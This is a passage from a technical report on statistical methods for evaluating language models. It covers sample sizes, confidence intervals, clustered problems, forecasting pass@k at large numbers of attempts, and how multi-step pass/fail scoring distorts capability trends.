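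A tester who wants to know how well one model would do on new problems should therefore mainly use more problems, while one who wants to compare similar models on an existing benchmark should use more runs. Estimating a trend involves both goals. If every model faced the same problems, the slope of the trend is usually better known than its height, because the effects of problem selection partly cancel between models. To put an error bar on the slope, the forecaster can draw a bootstrap sample of problems, apply the same sample to every model, refit the trend, and repeat. This also accounts for the weaker cancellation between models far apart on the trend, which may succeed on quite different problems.

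More runs cannot fully make up for having too few tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts late flights. They scored each resulting program by how often it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. With three runs per pairing, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Reliable rankings would take an estimated 39 to 113 runs per pairing and would still apply only to this task.

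### How many problems a comparison needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, works out the number of shared problems needed when each model answers each problem once:

problems needed = (2.8 / gap)² × variance of the difference on one problem

The difference is 1 if only model A passes, −1 if only model B passes, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is

m_A(1 − m_A) + m_B(1 − m_B) − 2r · √[m_A(1 − m_A) · m_B(1 − m_B)]

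where m_A and m_B are the two models' scores and r is the correlation between their results. The more often the models pass and fail the same problems, the larger r is and the fewer problems the comparison needs.

If the scores are 65% and 60% and r is 0.3, the test needs 1,028 shared problems. With separate problems for each model, the test would need about 1,470 per model. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, sharing problems typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15.

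Power calculators designed for separate samples can give the wrong number here. Some return 736 problems per model for this example, and multiplying by 1 − r to allow for the pairing gives 515, half the correct number. The tester should compute the variance of the difference directly.

The next table gives the formula's results for the main benchmarks, using the variance from the example. It also gives the standard error of a single score of 50%.

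| Benchmark | Problems | Standard error of one score | Smallest gap likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 points | 29 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 points | 13 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | 7 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.7 points | 2 points |

These gaps assume one run per model, and averaging several runs would shrink them. Even a large benchmark can fail to separate models with similar scores. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were smaller than 2.8 standard errors. That threshold is stricter than the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance at the 5% level.

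### Intervals for small benchmarks

On the 30 problems of one year's AIME, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of about 18 points either way. The usual formula for that margin is

score ± 1.96 × √[score × (1 − score) / N]

The margin of error calculation relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. This approximation becomes inaccurate when there are few results and the score is near 0 or 100%. For example, a model that passes all 30 problems gets a margin of zero, as if its true score were certainly 100%.

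Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true score that would be compatible with the observed one, using the variance that each candidate score would itself produce:

[score + z²/(2N) ± z · √(score × (1 − score)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96 for 95%

The Bayesian alternative treats all true scores from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. After the test, the true score follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

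| Passed out of 30 | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32.1% to 67.9% | 33.2% to 66.8% | 33.1% to 66.9% |
| 29 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% | 83.3% to 99.2% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The choice of method for computing a confidence interval hardly matters when a model scores 50%, but it does near 100%, where strong models score on older competitions. Suppose a model's true score is 95% and it is tested on 30 problems. It passes all 30 problems 21% of the time, and the usual normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which excludes the true score. Counting the other cases where the interval misses, the "95%" interval contains the true score only 78% of the time.

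Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on simulated tests with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Simple bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small sets. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true score about as often as they should, even on the smallest sets. They also match the usual formula on large sets, so there is little reason not to use them everywhere.

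Both formulas assume one run per problem, so entering eight runs on each of 30 problems as 240 results would repeat the pooling mistake. Bowyer and colleagues also describe a Bayesian model for grouped results, in which each group has its own success rate and the rates follow a beta distribution around the overall score. In their simulations of small grouped tests, this model was the only method whose intervals were right at every size. A tester with repeated runs can use it by treating each problem as a group.

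### Bayesian scores from repeated runs

Hariri and colleagues apply the Bayesian idea to each problem separately. They start by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the estimate for the problem is (c + 1)/(n + 2), and the benchmark score is the average of these estimates. Its variance is

(1/N²) Σ (c + 1)(n − c + 1) / [(n + 2)²(n + 3)]

summed over the problems. To compare two models, the tester divides the difference between their scores by the square root of the sum of their variances and declares a winner only if the result is large enough. The method gives a usable error after a few runs, even for a model that passed everything. It also extends to graded answers, such as full credit, partial credit and none.

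When every model has the same number of runs, the Bayesian scores rank models exactly as average accuracy does, so the method's contribution is an error estimate. This estimate applies to performance on the fixed benchmark, because the formula includes only uncertainty about each problem's success probability p. It doesn't measure uncertainty about how a model would do in next year's competition.

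Bayesian scores can distort a trend when models have different numbers of runs. The estimate pulls each problem's score towards 50%, and the pull is stronger with fewer runs. A model with an average accuracy of 90% gets a Bayesian score of 76.7% from four runs and 88.8% from 64. If last year's model had four runs and this year's had 64, the trend would show a gain of 12 points even if both had an average accuracy of 90%.

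The pull toward 50% comes from the starting assumption that each of the 30 values of p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This implies that their average is near 50%, with a standard deviation of only 5.3 points. A model that passes all 30 problems four times out of four therefore gets a score of 83.3% with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which seems far too pessimistic after 120 passes in 120 attempts. Hariri and colleagues show how to convert the error back to the scale of the plain average by multiplying it by (n + 2)/n. The tester would then report 100% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, which is the safer form for a trend.

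A test of the method covered 20 models, with 80 runs per problem on four sets of competition problems. On AIME 2025, the models fell into only 11 distinct ranks when models that could not be separated shared a rank. In the worst resampled case for 11 models, the order on AIME 2025 was still changing after 80 runs.

The method can also start from an earlier model's results instead of the neutral assumption. In simulations, a small amount of data from the earlier model improved the ranking when there were few new runs, but too much made it worse. This option is a poor choice for forecasting because it pulls each new score towards the old one and flattens the trend.

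### Problems and runs that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the problems are independent draws from the wider class. Many benchmarks contain related problems, such as variants of one template or bugs from one codebase. If each source supplies m problems, and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

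design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Pooling repeated runs goes wrong by the same formula, with problems as the sources and runs as the related items.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how drawing problems from fewer templates affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Qiu scored a small Qwen model on many different tests of 100 problems each. The standard deviation of its score across tests was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

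The estimated correlation was 0.74, which makes the design effect 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. A hundred problems from ten templates therefore give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The spread increased even more than this formula predicts, because drawing 100 templates from a pool of 250 made the 100-template version of the test unusually stable.

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 codebases. Results on tasks from the same codebase are only weakly correlated, at about 0.034 for a typical agent, but with about 42 tasks per codebase, this is enough to multiply the variance by 2.4 (the design effect). As a measure of how agents do on Python codebases in general, the benchmark has a standard error about 1.5 times that of 500 unrelated tasks. Unequal group sizes increase it further. Clustering can also leave more close rankings unresolved. When Kotawala allowed for the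 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, the number of unresolved gaps in the top ten rose from four to six.

The standard remedy is to resample whole sources instead of single problems, which works only when there are many sources. In Qiu's tests, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 85% with ten, and 53% when 40 SWE-bench tasks came from only two codebases. The alternative is to estimate ρ from other results, such as the published scores of earlier agents, and multiply the ordinary margin by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for pass@1, but only to 76% for pass@16 on ten templates, so margins for large k need a separate check.

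Results on different problems can also be correlated within a run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one setup on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks in which a language model judges the results. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, averaging 69.4% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the outcomes on the 95 tasks were independent, the standard deviation would be at most √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points, the value for equally hard tasks. The excess could be chance, since a standard deviation from 23 runs is itself uncertain by about 0.8 points. But tasks nearly always differ in difficulty, which lowers this limit, so something may have raised or lowered many results together within a run, such as a tool that was down or a change in the judge.

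A tester with several full runs can check for this by comparing the standard deviation of the run scores with √(within / N). If the standard deviation is clearly larger, the runs share some influence that the formulas leave out. Running more problems on the same day would not average it out, so the tester should spread the runs over different days and machines and measure error by the variation between complete runs.

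## Predicting success at more attempts than were sampled

The error bars so far apply only when the tester has sampled at least k attempts per problem. A forecaster with 16 answers per problem may want pass@1,000, because an operator could afford 1,000 attempts at each problem. No unbiased estimator exists when k is larger than the number of samples, n, so the forecaster must either assume a form for the difficulty distribution or accept a range of possible values.

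### A power law in the number of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem from models in the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families. Pass@k usually kept rising up to k = 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On 128 MATH problems, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%.

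Most of the curves roughly followed the power law from the start of this report, −log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b). The table shows how closely Llama-3-8B-Instruct followed it on the MATH problems. The scores for 16 and 1,000 attempts come from *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026), a later analysis of the same answers.

| Attempts | pass@k | −ln(pass@k) | b, from this row and the one above |
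|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66.9% | 0.402 | |
| 100 | 82.9% | 0.188 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 93.3% | 0.070 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 0.016 | 0.65 |

An exact power law would give the same b in every row. Here b is steady up to 1,000 attempts and then rises, but the last value depends on just two problems that the model never solved. That value would have been 0.95 with one unsolved problem and 0.47 with three.

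Some curves do not follow the law. The same model's curve clearly departed from it on MiniF2F-MATH, where models write formal proofs for a proof checker. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to fit. Within a model family, the curves had similar shapes but started at different points, so raising pass@k from one level to another meant multiplying the number of attempts by about the same factor for each model.

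### Why the average falls more slowly than any one problem

On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. When this chance is small, it is almost equal to −log(pass@k), so −log(pass@k) should also fall exponentially. If p is 0.1, 10 attempts all fail 35% of the time, and 100 attempts all fail 0.003% of the time. A power law with b = 0.5 would fall only by a factor of 3.2 over the same range. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out this puzzle and confirmed on Brown and colleagues' Pythia data that the curve for each problem falls exponentially while the curve for the average follows a power law.

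The explanation is that a benchmark contains some problems with very small p. Suppose the success probabilities are spread uniformly from 0 to 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), with p running from 0 to 1

The expected share of problems still unsolved is 50% after one attempt, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Each problem's failure probability falls exponentially, but the overall rate falls more slowly because the easy problems are solved early and the harder ones remain. After 99 attempts, about 63% of the remaining failures come from the 1% of problems with a success probability below 0.01 per attempt.

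Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of success probabilities near zero is approximately D · p^(b − 1), then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ D · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the uniform case, D and b are both 1. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law in k implies a density of this shape near zero.

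When b is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, and extra attempts reduce the failure rate slowly. As *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out, halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is four times as many if b is 0.5 and 16 times as many if b is 0.25. On a single problem with p = 0.1, by contrast, about seven more attempts are enough to halve the failure rate each time.

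Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that real benchmarks have this shape because designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to write about benchmarks that produce a neat power law.

On a fixed benchmark of N problems, the power law cannot hold for arbitrarily large k. Once k is well above 1/p for the problem with the smallest positive p, the remaining failures fall exponentially with k. If some problems have p = 0, the curve levels off below 100%.

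Grading errors can cause the pass@k curve to level off. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 GSM8K problems within 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that the reference answer to the remaining problem was wrong. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions had a solution labeled correct that failed the tests. Forecasters who extrapolate a power law without accounting for such problems are predicting successes that the grader will never record.

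Brown and colleagues published their answers as a dataset, *Monkey Business*. It lets a forecaster backtest a method against 10,000 answers per problem.

### Extending a straight line

The simplest method estimates pass@k for every k from 1 to n, then fits a straight line by least squares:

log(−log(pass@k)) = log a − b · log k

The forecaster extends the line to the desired k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this kind of regression is unreliable. Least squares assumes that the points are equally precise, but their variances differ with k. The points are also far from independent, because on a problem with at least one pass and one failure, the estimate at any one k determines the estimates at all the others.

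Even with perfect data, the line can have the wrong slope, because the power law holds only for large k. In the uniform example, pass@1 is 50% and pass@16 is 94.1%. A line through these two points has b = 0.88, while the true b for large k is 1. Extending the line to 1,000 attempts gives 0.16% of problems still unsolved, but the true figure is 0.10%.

The error can be much larger if a slow decline hides behind a fast one. Suppose the share of unsolved problems is

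0.5 · k^(−1) + 0.01 · k^(−0.1)

At 10 attempts, the first term contributes 5 percentage points to the failure rate and the second contributes 0.8, so the fit depends mostly on the first term, which shrinks faster. At 1,000 attempts, the first contributes 0.05 points and the second 0.5, so about 90% of the failures come from the second term, which had little effect on the fit.

In their backtests, Kazdan and colleagues regressed log(pass@k) on log k, which models pass@k as a constant times a power of k. Forecasts from this model can exceed 100%, and they often did. For the two points in the uniform example, the model would predict a pass@1,000 of 242%. Brown and colleagues fitted a different formula, which always stays below 100%, so the poor backtest results are weaker evidence against it.

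### Fitting the difficulty distribution in bins

Another approach is to fit the difficulty distribution and calculate pass@k from it:

pass@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

Schaeffer and colleagues chose the fitted density f from a flexible family, such as beta distributions rescaled to end at a maximum below 1. These densities cannot be fitted to an observed rate of exactly zero, so the researchers divided the range of p into bins and put the problems with no successes in the lowest one. They then counted the problems whose observed rate c/n fell in each bin and chose the density that made those counts most likely.

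In tests on artificial data with a known b, using subsets of the problems and samples, the method's relative error in b was about a tenth of that from a straight-line fit. The straight-line fit needed 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to match this accuracy. On the full Pythia data, with 10,000 samples per problem, the two methods gave similar estimates of b.

A forecast of pass@k can be poor even when the estimate of b is good. Kazdan and colleagues found that forecasts from the binned fit were consistently too low at large k. The method compares observed rates with a distribution of true success probabilities, without accounting for sampling noise that moves problems between bins. With 16 samples, a problem with p = 0.1 has a 19% chance of no successes, which would put it in the lowest bin. Kazdan and colleagues also found that the fitted density put too much weight near zero, which they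 attribute to the unequal widths of the bins. They found no sound statistical basis for the formula that sets the maximum of the rescaled distribution.

### The beta-binomial fit

Kazdan and colleagues removed the bins. They assume that success probabilities follow an ordinary beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(b − 1) · (1 − p)^(d − 1). The probability of c successes in n samples on a randomly chosen problem is then

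C(n, c) · B(b + c, d + n − c) / B(b, d)

where B(x, y) is the beta function, the integral of p^(x − 1) · (1 − p)^(y − 1) from 0 to 1. They choose the b and d that make the observed counts on all the problems most likely. The forecast is

pass@k = 1 − B(b, d + k) / B(b, d)

With b = d = 1, the beta distribution is uniform and the formula gives 1 − 1/(k + 1), as before. For large k, the failure rate falls as k^(−b). The fit uses the counts directly, so it accounts for sampling noise and needs no special treatment for problems with no successes.

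The method also allows different numbers of samples on different problems. Kazdan and colleagues give each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far and break ties in favour of the problem with the fewest attempts. Easy problems soon collect successes, so sampling shifts towards the hard ones.

To justify this rule, they worked out the best allocation for a simple plug-in estimate of pass@k when the success probabilities are known. The number of samples for each problem should be proportional to

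√[p · (1 − p)^(2k − 1)]

To forecast pass@1,000, a problem with p = 0.0005 should get about 3,000 times as many samples as one with p = 0.01. The model is nearly certain to solve the second problem within 1,000 attempts, so measuring its p more precisely hardly changes the forecast.

One test used 64 artificial problems with uniformly distributed success probabilities and only 256 samples in total. The table gives the root mean squared error in predicted pass@1,000, in percentage points.

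| Method | Equal samples per problem | Extra samples for hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The uniform distribution is a beta distribution, so this test gives little evidence about what happens when the assumed form is wrong. Backtests on real data provide that evidence. Kazdan and colleagues made one set of forecasts from 10,000 samples per benchmark, or about 78 for each of the 128 MATH problems, and compared them with the results from 10,000 samples per problem. On MATH and CodeContests, the beta-binomial fit with extra sampling came closest to the measured curves. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

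Most of that improvement may come from the fit, since Kazdan and colleagues could not easily isolate the benefit of extra sampling on the real data. In artificial tests, extra sampling helped most when a benchmark had many easy problems and a few very hard ones. It helped little when most problems were hard, because the rule then spreads the samples almost equally.

The backtests cannot check forecasts beyond 10,000 attempts. Even with unlimited samples on every problem, the method converges to the forecast from the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the benchmark's true pass@k.

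### What n samples per problem can determine

Backtests show how well an assumed distribution worked on earlier data. Singh and Singh asked how much the samples could show without that assumption. They proved that the success counts from n samples per problem determine the first n moments of the difficulty distribution and nothing else. The j-th moment, m_j, is the average of p^j over the problems. The share of problems unsolved after k attempts is

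1 − k · m₁ + C(k, 2) · m₂ − C(k, 3) · m₃ + …, ending with the k-th moment

Pass@k therefore requires k moments, but the data supply only n. The known moments restrict the missing ones, but usually only to a range of possible values.

For example, suppose each problem gets two samples, and a third of the problems have no successes, a third have one and a third have two. The following three difficulty distributions all produce exactly these counts.

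| Difficulty distribution | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p uniform from 0 to 1 | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| p = 0 for a quarter of problems, 2/3 for the rest | 66.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| p = 1 for a quarter of problems, 1/3 for the rest | 66.7% | 98.7% | 100.0% |

The second and third rows are the extremes, so the identified interval for pass@1,000 runs from 75% to nearly 100%. Adding a million problems with two samples each would confirm the three equal shares more precisely but could not rule out any of the rows. Adding problems usually helped more than adding runs when estimating pass@1 on new problems, but here it cannot replace taking more samples per problem.

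A beta-binomial fit to these counts would give the uniform distribution, which reproduces them perfectly, and a forecast of 99.9%. The other two rows fit the counts equally well, so this perfect fit is not evidence against them.

The exponent b has the same weakness. Singh and Singh constructed, for any fixed n, two smooth densities that give identical success counts but have exponents of 1 and 2. A published exponent based on a few samples per problem therefore depends partly on the formula the forecaster chose.

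### The size of the ambiguity on real benchmarks

To see how much this matters, Singh and Singh treated each problem's success rate over 10,000 answers as its true p. They calculated the success counts expected from an unlimited supply of such problems with 16 samples each, then found the lowest and highest pass@1,000 compatible with those counts. Both Llama models are the Instruct versions.

| Model and benchmark | pass@1,000 | Identified interval from 16 samples | Highest failure rate divided by lowest |
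|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 183 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5% to 99.997% | 2,612 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 1.5 |

Singh and Singh report that the ambiguity in the failure rate ranges from a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600. The order is different in percentage points, where the 2,612-fold range covers only 7.5 points of pass@1,000 and the 1.5-fold range covers 27. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many problems a system will solve, though the ratio is better for estimating how rare failures will become.

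With 64 samples per problem, the MATH intervals shrank to about 0.2 and 0.1 points, and the other two shrank almost to single values. But these results assume that the counts are known exactly. In two of the four cases, the calculation for 64 samples needed more than 50 decimal digits of precision, which suggests that small errors in the counts could change the results a great deal. Counts from a real benchmark with 128 problems are far less precise than that.

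The width of the interval is also hard to guess in advance. The problems that cause the ambiguity mostly have p between about 1/k and 1/n. They lie below the resolution floor for n samples, but k attempts would solve many of them. The easy problems also affect the width, because the same n moments have to describe both easy and hard problems. When Singh and Singh changed only the easy problems in an artificial test with 16 samples per problem, the relative width of the interval varied by a factor of 28.

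### How the beta-binomial forecast missed on GSM8K

Singh and Singh also tested the beta-binomial fit on these benchmarks, using 64 samples for every problem instead of extra samples for hard ones. They fitted it to the counts from those samples and forecast pass@1,000. For comparison, they calculated pass@1,000 from all 10,000 answers, with a 95% interval for the uncertainty in each problem's p.

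| Model and benchmark | pass@1,000 from 10,000 answers | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 93.4% (92.9% to 94.0%) | 91.3% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 97.0% (96.6% to 97.3%) | 95.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.79% (99.62% to 99.91%) | 99.999% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 31.9% (30.9% to 33.0%) | 27.7% |

On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate was 0.001%. The data gave a central estimate of 0.21%, and the lower end of the interval was 0.09%, more than 85 times the forecast. Almost all of the estimated failure rate comes from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000. That problem has a 27% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which adds 0.21 percentage points to the average failure rate across the 127 problems. The model solved each of the other 126 more than 20% of the time, and a beta distribution that fits those problems gives almost no probability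 to a success rate as low as 0.13%.

The forecast was only 0.2 points from the measured pass rate, so the error matters mainly for predicting rare failures. In percentage points, the largest error was on CodeContests, where the forecast was 4.2 points too low. Part of that error depends on how the 87 of 140 problems that the model never solved are treated. In this table's comparison, each is assigned a small chance of success, while in the earlier table they are counted as impossible and pass@1,000 is 28.7%.

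The MATH results also show how to check a forecast against the identified interval. For Llama-3-8B, the interval from 64 samples ran from 93.2% to 93.4%, but the beta-binomial forecast was 91.3%. The two calculations treat rarely solved problems slightly differently, but for this model that changes pass@1,000 by only about 0.2 points. The beta distribution was therefore inconsistent with the 64-sample counts, and a forecaster with precise enough counts could have seen this without drawing more samples.

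### A bound from the share of unsolved problems

A forecaster can calculate a simpler, wider range by hand. Let F be the share of problems with no success in n samples. Singh and Singh show that, for k larger than n,

1 − F ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − F^(k/n)

Suppose a model leaves 40% of the problems unsolved after 16 samples. Ignoring sampling error, pass@1,000 is at least 60%, because extra attempts cannot undo a success. It would be exactly 60% if the model could never solve those problems and were certain to solve the others within 1,000 attempts.

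Pass@1,000 reaches its upper limit when all the problems are equally hard. Sixteen attempts at any problem would then all fail with probability 0.4, and 1,000 attempts would all fail with probability 0.4^(1,000/16), or about 10^(−25). Differences in difficulty can only raise this failure rate. Pass@1,000 therefore lies between 60% and nearly 100%.

The bound uses only the number of unsolved problems, so using the number of successes on each problem can narrow it. For example, if some problems had 15 successes in 16 samples and others had none, the problems would be very unlikely to be equally difficult. Sampling error widens the range again. In simulations based on Llama-3-8B's MATH results, with 16 samples on each of 128 problems, the typical 95% interval from this method was 58% to nearly 100%.

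Ye reaches a similar conclusion for the fixed-benchmark target. He considers every difficulty distribution that could plausibly have produced the observed counts and finds the lowest and highest pass@k among them. These intervals have at least their stated coverage for any number of problems and samples, and they hold for all values of k at once. When k is far above n and some problems remain unsolved, the upper limit is close to 100%, so only the lower limit is informative. Ye notes that the much narrower ranges of parametric forecasts come from the assumed model.

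### A forecast recorded in advance

Most backtests use data that already existed when the researchers designed the method. Yang ran a stricter test on several trained versions of one small Qwen model. He fitted difficulty distributions to the first 256 samples per problem, without assuming a beta or any other particular shape, and recorded the fits before drawing the deeper samples used to measure pass@4,096. The table shows each trained version's lead over the base model in percentage points.

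| Training | Forecast lead at k = 4,096 (90% interval) | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 4 attempts per problem | +1.2 (−2.2 to +3.9) | −0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 attempts | −1.9 (−4.5 to +1.9) | −0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 16 attempts | −0.4 (−4.0 to +3.1) | −0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4 attempts, weaker penalty for changing the model | −2.0 (−4.5 to +1.4) | −0.5 |
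| Reference solutions | −0.3 (−2.7 to +3.1) | +0.8 |

All five intervals contained the measured value, but they also all included zero, so the 16-fold extrapolation was too uncertain to show which model would lead. Two of the central forecasts had the wrong sign. The fits were better at predicting where the curves cross, giving k = 202, 196 and 196 for the first three versions, compared with measured crossings at 214, 178 and 234. But these crossings were below 256, so finding them did not require extrapolation.

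Yang's deeper sampling also offers an alternative to extrapolation. He sampled each model 4,096 more times on each of the 700 problems where at least one model had eight or fewer successes in 256 attempts. On the other 2,300, he assumed that every model would succeed within a larger number of attempts, which adds an error of less than 0.002 points. The two stages took about 3.6 million samples per model, compared with 12.3 million for 4,096 samples on every problem. Like Kazdan and colleagues' rule, this method concentrates sampling on hard problems, but its result does not depend on a beta distribution.

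### Reporting a forecast beside the interval

When direct measurement is too expensive, the range of possible values may be too wide for planning, and a parametric forecast gives a single testable prediction within it. The forecast is most credible when the same method has predicted held-out results on similar models and problems, at a similar ratio of k to n. A close fit to the first n attempts is much weaker evidence, because very different forecasts can fit them equally well.

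Singh and Singh recommend reporting the target and sampling design, an identified interval or a confidence region, and then each parametric forecast with its assumptions and held-out accuracy. In the example with 40% of problems unsolved after 16 samples, suppose the fitted beta distribution has b = 0.288 and d = 1. It reproduces the 40% and forecasts a pass@1,000 of 88%. The forecaster could report the results like this:

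| Quantity | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| pass@16 | 60% | Direct estimate |
| pass@1,000, possible range | 60% to nearly 100% | Share unsolved after 16 samples, before sampling error |
| pass@1,000, forecast | 88% | Beta-binomial fit, with its error in backtests from 16 to 1,000 attempts |

A bootstrap interval around the 88% would show how much the forecast changes with the sample of problems, assuming the beta distribution is correct. It would not include the error from choosing the wrong distribution, so it cannot replace the range in the second row. Fitting other plausible distributions to the same counts gives some idea of that error, though they may all fail to account for a single very hard problem like the one in GSM8K.

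## How pass/fail scoring changes the shape of a trend

Most capability forecasts compare a series of models rather than giving one model more attempts. Pass/fail scoring can distort the trend across models even when every pass rate is measured exactly, because underlying skill can improve steadily from one model to the next while the pass rate stays near zero and then climbs quickly.

### Tasks that need every step to be right

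Suppose a task has L steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, regardless of what happened on the others. If the grader accepts only a result with no mistakes, the success probability is

p = q^L

On a 20-step task, the probability of success is 1% if step accuracy is 80%, 12% if it is 90% and 82% if it is 99%. The table covers three task lengths, and the error rate per step halves from each row to the next.

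| Step accuracy | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.004% | 0.000% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% | 0.000% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 88.1% | 60.3% | 8.0% |
| 98.75% | 93.9% | 77.8% | 28.4% |

A forecaster who tests single steps sees progress slowing, since the gains shrink from 20 points to about one. On 20-step tasks, the same models seem to make no progress at first and then improve rapidly.

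Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task a model completes with probability s:

L = ln(s) / ln(q)

For an even chance of success, this gives a task length of about 7 steps at a step accuracy of 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Scores on short benchmarks can therefore show diminishing returns while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

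The number of steps also affects when success first becomes visible. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) considers answers with L fields that must all be correct. If the error rate per field falls as a power law in scale with exponent α, the scale needed to reach a given pass rate grows as L^(1/α). With α = 0.5, a task with four times as many fields needs 16 times the scale. In the paper's experiments on trained models, scores jumped on tasks with several fields and improved gradually on tasks with one.

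### What the independence assumption leaves out

Real models do not have a constant step accuracy. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then showed them one word per turn and asked them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would fall below 50% that soon only if it got fewer than 95.5% of turns right, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

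To find out why accuracy fell over a long conversation, the researchers edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was fully correct, and it fell further as they inserted more errors. Very large models lost almost no accuracy with a correct history, but they still made more mistakes after seeing their own errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not become less accurate after seeing their own errors.

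Steps can also become harder because the task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of small calculations in which each step uses the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. Most of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Forecasts for long tasks can therefore be too optimistic if they use step accuracy measured on short ones.

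Correlated errors, by contrast, can make the pass rate higher than the product formula predicts. In a 20-step task where 10% of steps are wrong on average, the pass rate could be as high as 90%, if all the mistakes fall in the same tenth of the runs, or as low as zero, if every run contains at least one. If the errors are independent, it is 12%. At a step accuracy of 99%, the possible range narrows to between 80% and 99%. When one mistake leads to more, the extra mistakes lower the measured step accuracy but not the pass rate, because the run has already failed, so the formula's estimate is too low.

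Self-correction also raises the pass rate. If a model corrects a share r of its mistakes, its effective step accuracy rises from q to q + (1 − q)r. With a step accuracy of 90%, correcting half of the mistakes triples the pass rate on a 20-step task, from 12% to 36%. If a model learns to check its work, its pass rate on long tasks could therefore jump even if q does not change.

### How a mix of difficulties bends the average

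Suppose each new generation of models multiplies the odds of passing every problem by 9. The three invented benchmarks below differ only in when their problems reach a 50% success probability.

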